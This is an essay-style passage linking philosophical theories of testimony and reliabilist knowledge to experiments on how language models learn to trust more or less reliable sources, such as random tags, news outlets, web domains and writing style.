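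Some things about a speaker's mind still matter. Sanford Goldberg describes an informant whose eyesight is slightly too unreliable to justify what she believes. He argues that a listener who takes her word for it doesn't know it either, even if it is true and the listener did nothing wrong. In another of Lackey's cases, an eye doctor wrongly warns Persia that her vision will be unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger and tells a friend, who comes to know that it was there even though Persia wasn't justified in being confident. The two verdicts are compatible because Persia's eyes were working, so ignoring the doctor didn't make her report less reliable, whereas the weak eyesight of Goldberg's informant did make hers less reliable.

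### A learner who believes everything

In Goldman's paper, a student called Humperdink learns bogus logic from Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches that any statement of the form "A or B or C …" with at least 40 parts is very probably true. Humperdink comes across such a statement and believes it because of Fraud's rule. One of its parts is "I exist", so the statement must be true whenever he believes it, but he hasn't noticed this. Goldman thinks the belief is obviously unjustified because a bad method produced it.

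Lackey also gives an example with a good source. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn would have believed this even if he had massive evidence that Kevin was lying or joking, so Lackey denies that Quinn knows it. If she is right, the second half of the transmission view is also false, because Kevin does know that he is moving.

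A model that absorbs every page equally has something of both problems when it learns from the fan site. The site has a low rate of truth, and a second objection concerns what could easily have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is safe if it would be true if the person were to hold it, and sensitive if the person wouldn't have held it had it been false. Fricker points out in *Unreliable Testimony* that the reliability that matters for knowledge concerns possible situations like these, while Goldman's condition on justification requires only a high share of truths.

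In this simple form, safety doesn't exclude the belief about Görlitz. Marwitz's birthplace is a settled fact, so in almost any similar situation where the model believes she was born in Görlitz, it will be right. Many defenders of safety therefore ask whether the same method could easily have produced a false answer to the same question. It could have, because if the owner's attention had slipped at that line, the model would have learned Graz in the same way.

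Some philosophers, known as reductionists, also require the hearer to have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Otherwise, they argue, we could justifiably believe a random blogger just because we knew nothing against him. But a model trained only on text has hardly anything except other testimony to check the fan site against. Taken strictly, the condition would exclude almost everything such a model learns, even from the best encyclopedia. Critics make a similar objection about young children, who haven't seen enough of the world to check what their parents tell them. Some philosophers respond by exempting children. Lackey instead asks less of hearers in general. They need only enough reason to make trust not irrational, provided the speaker is in fact reliable.

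### Could unreliable learning still give knowledge?

John Turri denies that knowledge requires reliability. He argues that knowledge is a kind of achievement and that achievements can come from unreliable abilities. One-year-olds are very unreliable walkers, but many of their early steps are achievements that show a developing ability to walk. If knowledge works the same way, an ability that usually fails can still produce knowledge when it succeeds. Turri also argues that we seem to gain knowledge by inferring the best explanation of our evidence, even if such inferences aren't reliable.

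Jonathan Dixon grants for the sake of argument that knowledge is a cognitive achievement, but replies that both of Turri's arguments fail and that knowledge requires reliability. One reason to resist the comparison with walking is that we treat a person who knows something as someone others can safely rely on, whereas a toddler can take a successful step without being likely to manage the next.

Even if Turri is right, the model's belief wouldn't necessarily be knowledge. A toddler's step succeeds because of the toddler's own ability, but the model's belief is true because the site's owner happened to copy one line correctly. The model did nothing to make that more likely. A model that could recognize careless pages a little better than chance would be a more promising example of unreliable knowledge.

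### Knowledge and testimony in language models

Philosophers disagree about whether these theories apply to language models. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) reviews five definitions of knowledge and restates each for models. The least demanding comes from Crispin Sartwell, who counts any true belief as knowledge. He excludes lucky guesses on the ground that a guess isn't a belief. If the model really believes that Marwitz was born in Görlitz, it knows this on Sartwell's definition even though its source was right only by luck, because the model isn't guessing.

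*The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs, but proposes that we judge their outputs as claims to knowledge. If a model with no access to tracking data tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified regardless of what happens inside the model. By the same standard, a confident answer about Görlitz is unjustified if it rests on one carelessly written page. The question of reliability therefore remains even if models have no beliefs.

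Another dispute concerns what users can learn from models. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the idea that models make "quasi-assertions", which lack the beliefs and intentions behind human assertions but may pass on information in the same way. On this view, it might be enough that some earlier information state reliably causes the sentence. This is close to Lackey's position on Bertha, whose neighbor learns from her words without sharing her beliefs. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) disagree, arguing in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. That requirement is reasonable for deciding who should answer for a mistake. It is less clear why learning should depend on it, since a company could accept full responsibility for a model's answers about composers without making any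 of them more accurate.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits the products of human testimony without taking part in it, since the model is neither a hearer who trusts a speaker nor a speaker who takes responsibility. On this account, the origin of the text supports a model's output only if the corrections people made to get closer to the truth survive selection and training. The paper also predicts, though this has not yet been shown, that training will preserve general patterns more consistently than information about who said what. If so, a model could retain Görlitz but lose the fact that it came from the fan site, which would make the claim harder to discount later.

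### Filtering, combining or choosing the text

Suppose developers train a model only on parish registers and carefully checked reference books, and it absorbs everything in them indiscriminately. Nearly all the birthplaces it learns are true, so on a simple reliabilist view its beliefs are justified. The worry is that, like Quinn, it would have believed anything. Goldman discusses a related case in which a benevolent demon arranges the world so that wishful thinking comes true. One suggestion he makes is to judge a process only by how it performs when nobody is manipulating the environment. Developers who select training text also arrange an environment, but they choose text that matches the world instead of changing the world to match people's wishes, as the demon does. We usually accept that children know what they learned from a good textbook, even though an editor checked it first. If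 we include the selection in the process, as Goldberg includes the informant, well-chosen text may be enough, though safety then depends on how easily a bad page could have got through.

A model that filters sources would need less protection, because it would absorb a claim more strongly from a register than from a fan site. Experiments suggest that models can learn to discount a source to some extent. But filtering wouldn't turn the fan site's correct claim about Görlitz into knowledge, because a good filter would leave the model with little or no belief about Marwitz's birthplace until it found a better source.

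Combining sources could give the model knowledge even if each source was weak. If a concert program, a school list and a letter all put Marwitz in Görlitz, and their authors didn't copy from one another, their agreement is much better evidence than any one of them. This works only if the sources don't share their mistakes. A model would need some way of telling that the four hundred copies of Graz all go back to one careless page in order to give them no more weight than that page.

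## Learning which source to trust: random tags, news outlets and web domains

In ordinary training, nobody marks pages as reliable or unreliable, so a model that filters its sources would have to learn which ones to trust. Statements in a parish register mostly agree with other text about the same people, while those on a careless fan site often conflict with it. A model could learn this difference while learning to predict text, and then learn more from new pages of the register than from new pages of the site. Experiments published in 2023 and 2024 tested parts of this ability on artificial data, and researchers have since added source labels to pretraining on real web pages.

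### Two tags and 4,000 famous people

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) labelled sources with "tags", random strings of six characters, so that the labels would have no prior meaning for the model. With labels such as "Wikipedia" and "4chan" (an anonymous message board), the model might have relied on what it had already learned about those sites. They fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, on short texts about the 2,000 men and 2,000 women who had the most Wikipedia readers in a database of notable people.

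Most of these people got a random string as an alias. The training texts were either definitions or question-answer pairs. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". A question-answer pair used only the alias, for example asking what xyz did and answering "queen". Each person had six questions, about gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. No text contained both a definition and a question, so the model could connect them only through its weights. The researchers also replaced exact dates with centuries or decades, because a birthday of 20 July 356 BC would reveal that an alias stood for Alexander the Great even without a definition.

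In the first stage of training, one tag was reliable. If it introduced xyz as Cleopatra, the answers to the five training questions about xyz were all true of Cleopatra, so a model that treated xyz as Cleopatra could predict them from what it had learned about her in pretraining. The researchers kept a sixth question for testing. The other tag was unreliable. It might introduce abc as Socrates when the answers about abc described someone who lived in the UK, so treating abc as Socrates would make the model's predictions worse. Each tag introduced 1,000 people. For comparison, another 400 people had aliases but no definitions, and 400 kept their real names.

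The second stage contained only definitions, using new aliases for new people, with 320 people for each tag. For example, the reliable tag might introduce bgn as Charles Darwin, and the unreliable tag might introduce qwe as Marie Curie. The researchers then asked all six questions about each alias and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition. For bgn, correct answers included a birth in the 19th century and British nationality. Because the researchers scored answers as if both tags' definitions were true, a difference in scores shows how much more the model internalized one tag's definitions than the other's, meaning that it treated them as true when answering related questions. The scores don't measure how well the model avoided falsehoods.

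The model did better on aliases that the reliable tag had introduced. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Some algorithms explicitly aim for meta-learning, or learning how to learn, by searching for weights that make later training especially effective. Here, ordinary training had a similar result. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition. The model had learned to predict Curie's name after her alias just as well as Darwin's after his, but it used the information about Curie less. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people, so the particular strings can't explain the difference.

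The researchers plot the accuracies instead of listing them, and describe the differences as "small but significant". When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, overall accuracy was lower but the gap between the tags was wider. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with misleading definitions than on aliases with none, so it must have partly internalized the misleading definitions despite their unreliable tag, even though this made its training answers harder to predict. The researchers think seeing an alias next to a name was probably enough for the model to associate them.

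One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. The second stage also included 320 people introduced by a third tag, which the model had never seen before. On direct questions about names, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, though a source with no record should presumably get less trust than one that has always been right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why. When they trained on the material from both stages together, the results fell in the expected order. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, and something else about the first stage made both familiar tags less effective. If so, the experiment is better evidence that models can learn to distrust a source than that they can learn to trust one.

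### When the effect appears

The tags so far were perfectly consistent, which real sources rarely are. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore varied α, the share of the reliable tag's definitions in the first stage that agreed with the question-answer pairs. The same share of the unreliable tag's definitions disagreed with them. At α = 0.5, a tag gave no information about whether its definition was right, so the model didn't distinguish between the tags. It still internalized definitions that agreed with the answers more than definitions that didn't. The gap between the tags grew as α increased.

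At α = 0.95, the tag had more effect than the evidence about the individual alias. The model internalized the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though its training data included question-answer pairs that contradicted the false definitions. People treat a good reference book similarly. If the parish register had a copying error in Helene Marwitz's entry, a model trained this way might accept the error over the fan site's correct account. Trusting the register would still be more reliable overall.

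Word order also made a large difference. The researchers tried all six orders of tag, alias and entity. On direct questions about names, the effect appeared only when the entity came last, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" or "xyz qwerty Cleopatra". If the alias came after the entity, the model performed very badly and the tags made no difference. This is consistent with the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model that has only read Cleopatra's name followed by her alias has learned to predict the alias from the name, but the test requires it to predict the name from the alias. On the ordinary questions, a weaker effect also appeared with the order alias, entity, tag. The benefit of a good source may therefore depend on phrasing. "Helene Marwitz was born in Görlitz" seems more useful for a question about her birthplace than "Görlitz was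 the birthplace of Helene Marwitz", however trustworthy the page is.

The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models, partly because the task requires background knowledge. A model can only detect that a definition of abc as Socrates conflicts with an answer about the UK if it has learned that Socrates didn't live there. The researchers also found the effect in larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. They report a replication in T5, which has a different architecture, but it is less convincing because accuracy fell during some of the training and two-stage training showed no clear effect with a second dataset, about films and books.

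The effect also depended on the batch size, which is the number of training examples whose corrections the training procedure averages before each weight update. The effect weakened as Krasheninnikov and colleagues increased the batch size, and it practically disappeared when each update used almost the whole dataset. But the model's accuracy on everything else also fell, so the larger batches may simply have made it learn less.

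The effect didn't require pretraining on language. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on definitions that matched aliases with numbers from 0 to 99, and asked whether an alias's number appeared in a list. The effect was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs. It also appeared in an image model that read grids of handwritten digits, where the tag was a pattern of black and white squares. These results make it less likely that the effect depends on a peculiarity of language models, but they don't show how large it would be for ordinary text.

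### Aligned gradients or selective retrieval?

The simplest explanation is that the model learned to read the reliable tag as "is" and the unreliable tag as "isn't". If the second definition means "qwe isn't Curie", the model is right not to treat qwe as Curie. Krasheninnikov objects, in his summary of the paper published under the same title, that this would explain how a model uses a tag it is currently reading, but not why the tag changes what the model learns from the text. The researchers also trained a model on the second-stage definitions with the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model internalized the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where a person lived. Tags whose meaning the model already knew therefore did not reproduce the whole effect.

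Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two other explanations. One concerns gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text describes how that loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. If the gradients for a definition and a related question point in similar directions, learning the definition also makes the right answer to the question more likely. With plain gradient descent and a small step of size η, training on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

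−η (∇Def · ∇QA),

where ∇Def and ∇QA are the two gradients and the dot is their inner product. A positive inner product therefore means that the definition helps with the question.

The proposal is that the first stage aligned these gradients more for the reliable tag. Using its definitions helped with the questions, so alignment reduced the loss. For the unreliable tag, alignment would have pushed the model towards wrong answers. To test this, the researchers calculated the average

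E[ρ] = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇Defᵢ, ∇QAᵢⱼ),

where n is the number of definitions, k is the number of questions about each one, and ρ is a measure of how well two gradients align. Their main choice for ρ was cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. They took the measurements on the second-stage definitions before the model had trained on any of them. The gradients for Darwin's definition and the questions about his alias, for example, would enter the average for the reliable tag. That average was higher than the average for the unreliable tag.

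This is good evidence that the first stage had already changed how the model would learn. But given the first formula, it nearly restates the result, because a definition that helps more with related questions must have a larger inner product with them. It also doesn't explain why the first stage aligned the gradients in this way. The researchers suggest that training in small batches may be responsible, because it tends to favor weights at which gradients for different examples vary little. The effect shrinks with larger batches, which supports this. A third measure, the squared distance between gradients, is more closely related to their variance, but it did not support the explanation. It showed no difference between the tags, or possibly a difference in the opposite direction. This is probably because the reliable tag's gradients were longer, since the squared distance |a − b|² = |a|²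 + |b|² − 2(a · b) can grow with the lengths of a and b even as they become better aligned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that alignment is probably part of the mechanism but that its cause is unclear.

The other explanation is selective retrieval. On this account, the model stores definitions in slightly different ways depending on the tag, and in the first stage it learns to retrieve only those with the reliable tag when answering questions. New definitions would be stored in the same way as earlier ones with the same tag, so the model would keep retrieving only the reliably tagged ones. It would learn Curie's alias properly but not retrieve it when answering questions.

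If the model retrieved a definition's tag to determine whether to use the definition, its activations while answering should contain some trace of the tag. To look for one, the researchers gave the model questions about aliases from the first stage and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations which tag had introduced each alias. With the standard order of tag, alias and entity, the probe did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. It also couldn't distinguish aliases that had been defined from those that hadn't. When the alias came before the tag, the probe succeeded. But the reliable tag had an advantage in both orders, so the effect doesn't seem to require a recoverable record of the tag.

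A failed probe isn't conclusive, because the model could have recorded the tag in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. The researchers also suggest a version of selective retrieval that is consistent with the result, in which the model looks only where it stores the reliable tag's definitions and otherwise retrieves noise. But they find it odd that the model would then show no sign of having retrieved noise.

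If the model kept no record of its sources, it could discount a source while learning and then forget which one it had discounted. Goldman's theory allows for such forgetting, but it makes the belief harder to correct. If the model had learned a thousand birthplaces from a reference book and a user then told it that the book was a forgery, it could not find the beliefs it ought to give up. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicted roughly this loss of information about sources.

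Krasheninnikov and colleagues list the lack of a conclusive explanation as the main limitation of their work. They also give no formal definition of internalization, and they used only toy datasets. A further difficulty is that the tag they call reliable agrees with the rest of the training data, which a real source can do without being accurate. They warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent. If four hundred websites have copied Marwitz's birthplace and other claims from the fan site, the fan site predicts other text very well. A model that learns from such agreement might rely on it more because of the copies.

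### Two news outlets that disagree

Each alias in the tag experiments had only one definition. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when two sources contradict each other. They invented 60 chatbots, each with a task such as answering in German, and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. In the training data, the two outlets described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unattributed descriptions that matched one outlet's version. The reliability of TechNews was the share of these 40 for which the unattributed descriptions matched its version, and for the rest they matched the BusinessNews version.

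The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 five times at each level of reliability, then asked it what the other 20 chatbots did. The training data contained two conflicting descriptions of each and no indication of which was correct. The last column of the table is calculated from their results. The calculation assumes that the outlets are equally reliable about these 20 chatbots, that the model always gives one of the two descriptions, and that its choice doesn't depend on which is true.

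| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that match TechNews | Answers that would be true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 75% | 92% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |

The model clearly responded to the outlets' records. At 75% reliability, it followed TechNews in nearly all of its answers, rather than in three quarters of them. That is the right policy if it has to give a single answer and knows nothing else about the chatbot, but it limits the accuracy of the model's beliefs to that of its better source. With an outlet that is right three times out of four, about 71% of the answers would be true, which is below a 75% threshold for justified belief.

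At 50% neither outlet was more reliable, but the model still slightly favored TechNews. This could be chance, since there were only 20 test chatbots, or GPT-3 may already have been biased toward technology publications as sources on chatbots. TechNews was never the less reliable outlet in these tests, so any such bias would have improved the model's results in the other conditions too. It is unlikely to explain most of the result, however, because the preference was much weaker at 50%.

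The effect Berglund and colleagues found looks much larger than the one in the tag experiments, but their test was easier. The unattributed descriptions trained the model directly to describe a chatbot's task as TechNews did, and it could have learned to repeat whatever TechNews reported. They also trained the model in a single stage, so we can't tell from their experiment whether it learned less from BusinessNews or stored both descriptions equally well and chose between them when asked.

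The test measured only recall, since the model had to name a chatbot's task rather than perform it. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the model would behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet described, but the early results were inconclusive. Their other experiments suggest that recalling a description is easier than acting on it. By Schwitzgebel's behavioral standard, a model that can report what TechNews wrote about a chatbot but doesn't act accordingly at most partly believes it.

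### Junk text and a label for the rest

Learning from a bad source can also make a model worse at learning from a good one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with invented biographies like those Zucchet and colleagues used. They treated a piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthday" and a date. They used a model's accuracy to estimate the minimum number of bits of knowledge it must have stored, then divided this by its number of parameters. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about one.

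Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk to the training text. One eighth of the text was "useful" and described a limited number of people, each of whom appeared 100 times. The rest was junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million different people. Few of them appeared even once, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models for eight times as long, so that they still encountered each useful fact 100 times, but the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than models trained without junk. The loss was smaller when the useful facts appeared more often, but some remained after 1,000 encounters.

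In another version, every useful biography began with the same special token, a mark that the junk did not have. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every paragraph from Wikipedia. To illustrate their results, consider a model with 100 million parameters that would store 100 million bits after 100 encounters with each fact and no junk:

| Encounters with each useful fact | Stored with junk, no label | Stored with junk, useful text labeled |
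|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million bits | 50 million bits |
| 300 | 33 million bits | 100 million bits |
| 600 | 67 million bits | not reported |
| 1,000 | 77 million bits | not reported |

With the label and 300 encounters, the model stores as much as it does from 100 encounters without junk. It had to learn from training alone that labeled text was worth storing and other text was not, much as Pythia had to learn which tag was consistent.

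But all the biographies in this experiment were invented, and the "useful" ones were no more accurate than the junk. They differed only in describing the same people repeatedly, which made facts about those people worth storing. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the junk with repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, these did not harm the model's other knowledge.

A model that judges sources by this kind of usefulness can favor the wrong one. It would treat a parish register that records thousands of obscure people once each as junk, because nothing it learned from one entry would help with the next. If a network of websites repeated the same false biographies in different words, the model would treat the network as useful, and labeling its pages would help the model learn the falsehoods. Domain labels could therefore make a model more efficient without making its beliefs more reliable.

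A later study, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), used a mixture closer to real training data. It combined synthetic biographies with real educational web pages to train models with between 70 million and one billion parameters. Ordinary web pages are a more realistic distraction than 100 million invented biographies, but the biographies in this experiment still aren't sources with a record of being right or wrong.

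### Web addresses in pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that adding a domain name to every page would let models learn which domains are good. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried this on real web text with models of 600 million to eight billion parameters. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The model read the domain but was not trained to predict it. The last 10% used documents without domains, so that the model would also work without them. Without this last stage, a model averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when the domain was missing, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training.

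With the full method, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens of text. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues could run each experiment only once, although they argue that chance variation should be small.

Gao and colleagues' experiments don't establish whether the model learned which sites to trust. When they replaced each domain with a random string, always using the same string for the same site, the gain stayed the same. The model therefore didn't need to recognize the name "Wikipedia", just as Pythia didn't need a meaningful tag, and it could have learned each site's quality from its pages. But labels that described a document's topic, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well, and a topic reveals little about whether a page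 is accurate. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give priority to useful sources, or that the labels may simply help it organize a large and varied body of text, with no knowledge of which parts are good.

Labels also changed how the finished model answered. It scored 60.9% on a test of common-sense questions when the address of a trivia site, www.factmonster.com, came before the question, 53.6% with 4chan's address, and 54.7% with no address. The model had learned to associate better answers with the trivia site, but it may only be imitating each site, so the gap doesn't show that it believes one more than the other. Its score with no address was much closer to its 4chan score, so learning this association didn't lead it to give the better answers by default.

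Later experiments make the gains look less dependable. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Adding full web addresses again helped, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. On those tests, the model with addresses needed just 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training. Without examples, the two models scored almost the same (46.9% and 46.7%). The researchers also could not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because they used different data, models and tests.

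They also labeled documents with quality scores, which seem closer to what a model would need to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, but the scores didn't help. In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that the scores had been too coarse, because rounding had left only three levels. With a scale at least ten times finer, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Combining the fine scores with web addresses brought no further gain by the end of training.

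Their scores rate how educational a page is, not how accurate. A well-organized lesson with a wrong date could score higher than a bare but correct list of baptisms. The problem with web addresses is that they often end with a summary of the page, so a model given "Helene-Marwitz-biography" can copy some of the words it has to predict. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues think that part of the faster fall in training loss comes from this copying, which has nothing to do with reliability.

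Labels that contained no information gave a more promising result. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put the same five new tokens in front of every document. The average score rose from 46.7% to 47.1%, and the model's attention to these tokens came to reflect the quality of the document. This suggests that a model can infer something about quality from the text itself, perhaps by detecting careless writing on a fan page even if nobody has labeled the site.

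Labels may weaken this ability. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels became worse at inferring hidden properties of a text, such as its source or topic, from a short prompt, but caught up when prompts were longer. That fits the finding of Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi that web addresses helped only when the prompt included several worked examples. A question about where Marwitz was born contains very little text to infer anything from, so a model that relied on labels during training might be at a disadvantage.

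None of these pretraining experiments repeats the crucial step of the tag experiments at a larger scale. Researchers would have to put new claims about particular entities on reliable and unreliable domains, keep the pages otherwise equal, and test which claims the trained model internalized. Average scores on general tests can't show whether a model favors claims from reliable domains, because it could improve on all of those tests and still learn Marwitz's birthplace equally well from either site.

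### Reputation and reading

Models can also learn about a real news outlet from what other people write about it, which was impossible with the random tags. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models trained on both images and text have expectations about the credibility of news outlets, and compares them with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses publishers. The comparison covers only eight outlets and mostly English-language news, and the researchers treat the ratings as one contested professional standard, not as the truth about each outlet. A model may have learned these expectations because an outlet's claims tend to fit other text, or because other text describes the outlet as respectable. In the second case, the model's trust is itself based on testimony and is only as reliable as the people who gave it.

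*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark called Learn2Discern, which attributes altered answers to real news sites and separates models that misjudge a site's reliability from models that judge it correctly but give that judgment too little weight. The 1.6-billion-parameter model that gave better answers under a trivia site's address seems to have had something like the second problem.

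In that benchmark, the model can see the source while it answers. *The SMeL Test* (2025) also shows the model its sources, as documents labeled with web addresses. One thing it checks is whether the model refuses to copy an answer from an untrustworthy document. A model could pass such a test and still absorb the same document during training, when it doesn't decide whether to accept a claim. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents and found that changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed had no strong effect.

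## Conflicting biographies: frequency, writing style and where the conflict is stored

Few web pages have a reliability label, but readers can judge a page by how carefully its author writes and how many other pages agree with it. If a well-edited concert program gives Helene Marwitz's birthplace as Graz and a fan page full of spelling mistakes gives it as Görlitz, most people would believe the program. To test whether language models learn in a similar way, researchers train them on biographies that contradict each other and check which version the trained model assigns a higher probability.

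### Two universities for one person

Researchers invent the people for these experiments because a model might already have learned something about a real person that favors one version of the biography. They generate the biographies much as Zucchet and colleagues did, by filling templates with values from prepared lists. Those used by Zucchet and colleagues allowed 810 million different names and took birthplaces from the 800 largest cities in the world. To create a conflict, researchers pick a second set of values for the same name.

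In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 invented people a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 50 templates in each of several styles. To compare newspaper style with novel style, they described each person in five newspaper-style texts with one set of invented facts and in five novel-style texts with a different invented set, so both versions appeared equally often. They then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on all ten texts about each person.

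One of the invented people is Olivia Hamilton. Suppose that the newspaper-style texts place her at Stanford University and the novel-style texts place her at the University of Minnesota. After training, the researchers complete a short sentence about where she "received education" with each university in turn, and check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. If it is the one about Stanford, the newspaper style wins. The preference score for style A over style B is the share of comparisons that A wins:

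Pr(A, B) = (1/N) Σ 1[p(s_A) > p(s_B)],

where s_A and s_B are the two sentences, N is the number of pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 50% means that style made no difference overall. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so the score doesn't measure how firmly the model holds either version.

### Formal prose and bad spelling

The model favored formal styles over informal ones, but hardly distinguished between two formal styles or two informal ones. It also favored correctly spelled text.

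| Comparison (score of the first) | Average of five attributes | Birth date | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 62.6% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 57.2% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 61.3% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.4% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 55.5% |
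| Social media against novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 46.2% |

When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, without conflicting biographies, it also learned newspaper and scientific text faster. The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in three other models, two of which they trained and tested in Chinese. It ranged from 57.2% to 77.3%, and in one family of models it grew with model size.

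These effects are modest. If newspapers were always right and novels always wrong, a model that chose the more probable version would be right about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but below a 75% threshold for justified belief.

The model might have favored whichever version sounded more like the test sentence. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, and the model still favored newspapers over novels in 64.8% of comparisons. But the rewording lowered that share from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and raised it from 63.7% to 83.5% for university subjects. So for at least 23% of the people, which birth date was more probable depended on the wording of the test sentence. By Schwitzgebel's behavioral standard, the model doesn't have a settled belief about those birth dates.

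### Is it the style or the agreement?

Li and colleagues suggest that models favor formal prose because it agreed with other text more often during pretraining. This resembles the implicit meta-learning in the tag experiments, with style taking the place of the tag. To test the idea, they started with a cue that had no associations from pretraining. Before each biography, they put the name of a made-up newspaper from one of two groups, A and B.

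For some people, the training data also included biographies that named no newspaper. In the most unequal condition, nine of these agreed with the group A newspaper and one agreed with the group B newspaper. For the remaining people, the training data included only two conflicting biographies, one from each group. When the extra biographies agreed with both groups equally often, the model had almost no preference between the two versions for these remaining people. Its preference for group A's version grew as more of the extra biographies agreed with group A. The same thing happened when all the biographies came from one newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

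The model's internal representations of the two groups moved apart when the name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end. This makes sense because the model processes text from left to right, so a name at the end comes too late to help it predict the facts before it. A careless author's signature at the bottom of a page may therefore do little to reduce what a model learns from the page.

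The researchers then tried to undo the original preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when the extra biographies supported both styles equally, and it reversed when they supported the novels nine times out of ten. The model's preference for formal prose is therefore not permanent.

This shows that agreement can override a preference for a style, but not that agreement created the preference. Formal text might also be easier to learn for another reason, such as more predictable phrasing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to repeat the test during pretraining, and that their findings may not apply to real text. Even if they do, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, just as it didn't with the tags, because well-edited websites could all repeat the same coherent error.

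### The persona hypothesis

A model might also use style to infer what kind of source a text comes from. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models group sources with similar features into "personas". The BBC and the New York Times, for instance, write in a similar style and agree about the safety of Covid vaccines. A model that represents them as one type of source can treat either as reliable on a subject that only the other covers in its training data. The model can then develop a general distinction between truthful and untruthful text even if no single source is right about everything.

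Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe given only the model's activations as it processed a question could predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65%. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model infers a persona from the question, but they note that the probe may be detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

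They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. Human judges rated 31.7% of its answers as truthful before this training and 58.0% after it. Training on untruthful answers instead lowered the figure to 6.7%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so the improvement can't just be due to practice in answering questions. But it may partly come from a habit of answering "no", which is often right on this test because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error, whereas untruthful training lowered it to 30.7%.

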